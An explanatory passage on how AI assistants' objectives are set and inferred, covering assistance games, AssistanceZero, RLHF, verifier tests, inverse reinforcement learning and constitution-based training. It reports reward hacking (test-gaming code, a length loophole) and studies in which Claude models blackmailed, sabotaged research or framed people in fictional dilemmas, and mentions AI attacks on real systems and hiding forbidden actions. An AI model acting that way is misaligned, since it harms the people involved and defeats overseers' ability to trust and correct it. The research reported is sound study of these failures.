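Assistance games are also hard to solve. The 2016 paper showed that a single planner that can't observe θ could compute the best policies for both players. But the planner has to consider every combination of world state and possible reward, and how each action would change the robot's beliefs.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the players meet repeatedly, the person's needs change between rounds, and the assistant sees the score after each round. With ten possible needs and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, but the paper's algorithms avoid searching through them all. In the long run they guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have scored. Halving the average shortfall per round from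 that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. Particular games may be much easier than the worst case.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up exact solutions and trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the builder sees a plan of the house. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each correct change to the building earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

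A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the builder will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to search ahead through possible sequences of moves, as the AlphaZero program does in chess.

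The assistant also needed a simulated builder to practise with. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared several models of them. Models that planned well built much faster than people but predicted their actions badly. A model that copied people predicted their actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it had finished only 71 per cent of a house after 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people. A model that combined copying with planning finished 91 per cent and was nearly as accurate, so the researchers used it as the simulated builder. The table shows how much different assistants helped this builder.

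| Assistant | Builder's actions per house | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

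This is good evidence that a system can be useful while it is still working out the goal, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is weaker evidence about the critics' worry, because the test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same collection as the training houses, and the rule that a correct block earns a point was correct by design. None of the objectives the assistant considered would describe an owner who cared about something other than matching the plan, such as doing the roof alone.

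Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. A second model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the task was done. Because the score would come only after the conversation ended, the assistant would have a reason to ask what the user meant. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, giving the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. The judge's verdict or the tests would be a proxy objective, so the training would be open to reward hacking.

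## How are the objectives of language models set?

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. In the terms used for the vacuum robot, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are its policy. Developers first train this policy on a large amount of ordinary text, then adjust it in post-training so that it answers requests well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers use four substitutes, often together: example answers to copy, people's comparisons of answers, automatic checks, and written principles.

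### Answers to copy

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. This is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that most language model training is imitation, including the first stage, in which the model imitates ordinary text.

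Training a language model on text written by an expert minimises the sum of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the expert wrote. This sum weights all tokens equally. If the expert wrote "large" and the model gave "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.69. If the expert wrote a dose of 5 milligrams and the model gave 5 and 50 a probability of 0.5 each, the penalty is also 0.69. The example contains the right dose but doesn't indicate that the dose matters more than the adjective.

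Errors can also accumulate, as they do for a robot that copies actions, because the model trains on text that experts wrote but has to continue from its own text when it answers a request. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason to infer a reward from the demonstrations instead of training the model to copy them.

### Two answers at a time

People can often recognise a good answer even if they couldn't write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

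The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

This formula applies the Boltzmann-rational assumption to two options. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the denominator makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives 1 / [1 + exp(r_B − r_A)], so only the difference between the rewards matters. If people prefer A three times out of four, r_A − r_B is ln 3, or about 1.10. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, much as Rust did with engine replacements.

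The formula cannot fit every pattern of preferences. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the two differences in reward add up to 2.20, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C nine times out of ten. The real figure may be different, for instance if A and B differ in accuracy while B and C differ in style, and then no set of rewards fits all three figures.

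A shared bias causes more trouble, because the reward model treats it as a preference. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time because it looks more thorough. The reward model will then give the longer answer 0.41 points more (ln 1.5). Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which penalises the model for moving far from where it began. The best policy under this objective is

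P(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(reward/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the model gives the longer one 60 per cent of the time, just as the raters would. If β is 0.1, it does so 98 per cent of the time. (A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, fits this formula to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.)

Comparisons also need to cover the situations the model will face. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its RLHF data for good conduct were chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers later used the reward model from that time to select examples of good conduct by an agent with tools. Training on these examples worked less well than training on examples chosen by a language model that had been told what to look for.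 The researchers think the reward model was a poor judge of good behaviour in that setting.

### Tests and proofs

For some tasks, a program can score the model's output. It runs the model's code on a set of tests, or passes the model's proof to a proof checker, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score then doesn't depend on the raters' taste. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes checks on the final outcome from checks on each step of the reasoning. An outcome check gives full marks to a correct answer even if the argument for it is wrong. Checking each step requires a way to judge arguments.

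Tests are a proxy objective. If a developer tests a sorting program on 20 lists, a program that only stores the sorted versions of those lists will also pass. Using new lists each time would catch this, but not code that works but is impossible to maintain. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translates a conjecture into formal language and accidentally gives it contradictory conditions, a trivial proof will pass.

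Objective checks also cover only a small part of what people ask for, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). For the rest, developers need people's judgements, which are expensive, noisy and sometimes ambiguous.

It is hard to say how much misbehaviour comes from rewarding models for passing checks. Gray Swan and AISI measured cheating rates in finished models, whose training combined several sources, and neither varied the reward to see what changed. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) adds that a reward from automatic checks doesn't reveal which objective the model has learned.

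### Learning a reward from written answers

Expert answers are plentiful even for tasks with few automatic checks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives the example of highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Its method is a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in which both sides are language models that reason before they respond. One writes answers, and the other tries to distinguish them from expert answers.

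*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much simpler classifier, so that a person can read the learned reward. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the answer's length, and how much of the answer concerns each of several topics. The classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that the answer is the expert's. The reward is ln D. As the language model changes, PARED refits the classifier to the model's latest answers.

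The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not from people. On 800 new requests, a third model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

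| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Copying, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

The demonstrations contained useful information that copying had missed. PARED, which learned how GPT-5.1's answers combined all eight features, made the model better than copying alone did, while maximising the two scores made it worse. But when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 instead, maximising the two scores achieved a win rate of 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for PARED. All the win rates depend on one AI judge, which may favour a certain style or length.

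The learned reward favoured long answers, a loophole the researchers found by reading its weights. When they stopped refitting the classifier, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier rated these answers as more expert-like than the expert's own, and the win rate fell to 58.1 per cent. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

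Removing length from the list of features worked nearly as well, giving win rates of 84.6 per cent with refitting and 83.7 per cent without. As with the robots, the choice of features mattered a great deal. Refitting keeps the reward useful during training, but it also means the final classifier has guided only one model through one run. Another model trained on it from scratch could find a different loophole.

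### Reading the objective of a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a finished model's answers as demonstrations and infer the objective the model appears to follow. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text from each trained model well above toxic text from the same model before that training.

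The best recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text in 500 test sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. The researchers also trained fresh copies of the models with the recovered rewards. The table shows how often each version produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | Original reward | Recovered reward |
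|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward had the same effect as the original. The larger model's figures are less informative because the original reward had barely changed that model's behaviour.

These results are weaker evidence for auditing than they seem. The method relied on examples that the researchers had already labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have those labels. The recovered rewards were also slightly better at spotting toxicity than the classifier used to train the models. A faithful copy of the training reward would make the same mistakes as the classifier, so high accuracy doesn't show that the method recovered the actual objective.

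The recovered reward wasn't unique either. The method produced 60 reward functions, one after each round of fitting. Among eight that classified sentences well, some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor can't tell from these reward functions what this particular model is pursuing.

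*The Alignment Auditor* handles the ambiguity by assigning a probability to each possible reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir did. It tracks how the range of likely rewards narrows with more evidence, then tests the inferred reward by using it to train a model. This avoids relying too heavily on a single fit, though a successful test can't rule out other rewards that would have produced the same behaviour.

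### Written principles

A developer can also describe good behaviour in prose. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it intends for its models, and the document is the final authority for the rest of their training. Prose can cover matters that no test measures and can include reasons. But a training algorithm needs examples or scores, so a person or another model has to turn the principles into data. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic's study of 300,000 conversations, adds that no document can list in advance every value that will come up.

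Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of turning the principles into training data. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal. The table shows the average rate of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
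| Dilemmas like the test's, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet training on them had little effect. Training worked much better when the AI also explained why it was behaving well. Training on the advice in the last row worked equally well with a small fraction of the text, even though an AI that advises a user isn't facing the dilemma or acting itself.

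Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit to see which training carried over to situations unlike the test. In the audit, the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved scores on the test but not on the audit. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

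How well the examples reflected the principles had a large effect on the model's behaviour. To make the advice data, a model wrote each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Other training that looked nothing like the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chats about harmful requests brought a smaller gain, even though the model didn't need to use the tools.

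Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a possible reason why documents help. They trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both sets of principles, and the documents influenced which set each model adopted.

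Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over further than others, mainly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and warned that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey also had newer failures to consider, including attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Those incidents are a good reason not to take a near-zero score on the blackmail test as a sign that the wider problem is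 solved.

### Was the objective wrong, or did the model not learn it?

A model can misbehave because its training objective rewards the misbehaviour, or because the model failed to learn an objective that does not reward misbehaviour. Researchers often call the first a failure of outer alignment and the second a failure of inner alignment.

A developer can often tell a wrong objective from a failure to learn by scoring the bad behaviour with the training objective. PARED's frozen reward scored the overlong answers above the expert's, so the objective was wrong and the model had learned it. The sorting program that looks up stored answers also gets full marks, so its objective was wrong too. The second row of the table above is closer to a failure to learn, because every training example showed the right action and the model still misbehaved 15 per cent of the time.

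Many cases fall between the two because the training objective doesn't cover the situation. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. On their account, the models' safety training consisted mostly of chats, so in an unfamiliar role the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test that supports this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

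The researchers also considered whether the safety training itself had encouraged blackmail, or whether bad habits had spread from training on other skills. They rejected both explanations, partly because reinforcement learning kept improving the models' behaviour in their experiments. That is reasonable evidence against the first explanation but weaker against the second, because those experiments used only training tasks aimed at preventing harm.

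Whether a gap in coverage counts as a wrong objective depends on what we take the objective to be. The Claude 4 models had failed to learn how to behave if we judge them by Anthropic's intentions, but the chats they trained on had never covered the relevant behaviour. Outsiders can seldom investigate such cases because they don't have the training data or the reward model. They could infer a reward from the model's behaviour, but they would still need the original objective to compare it with.
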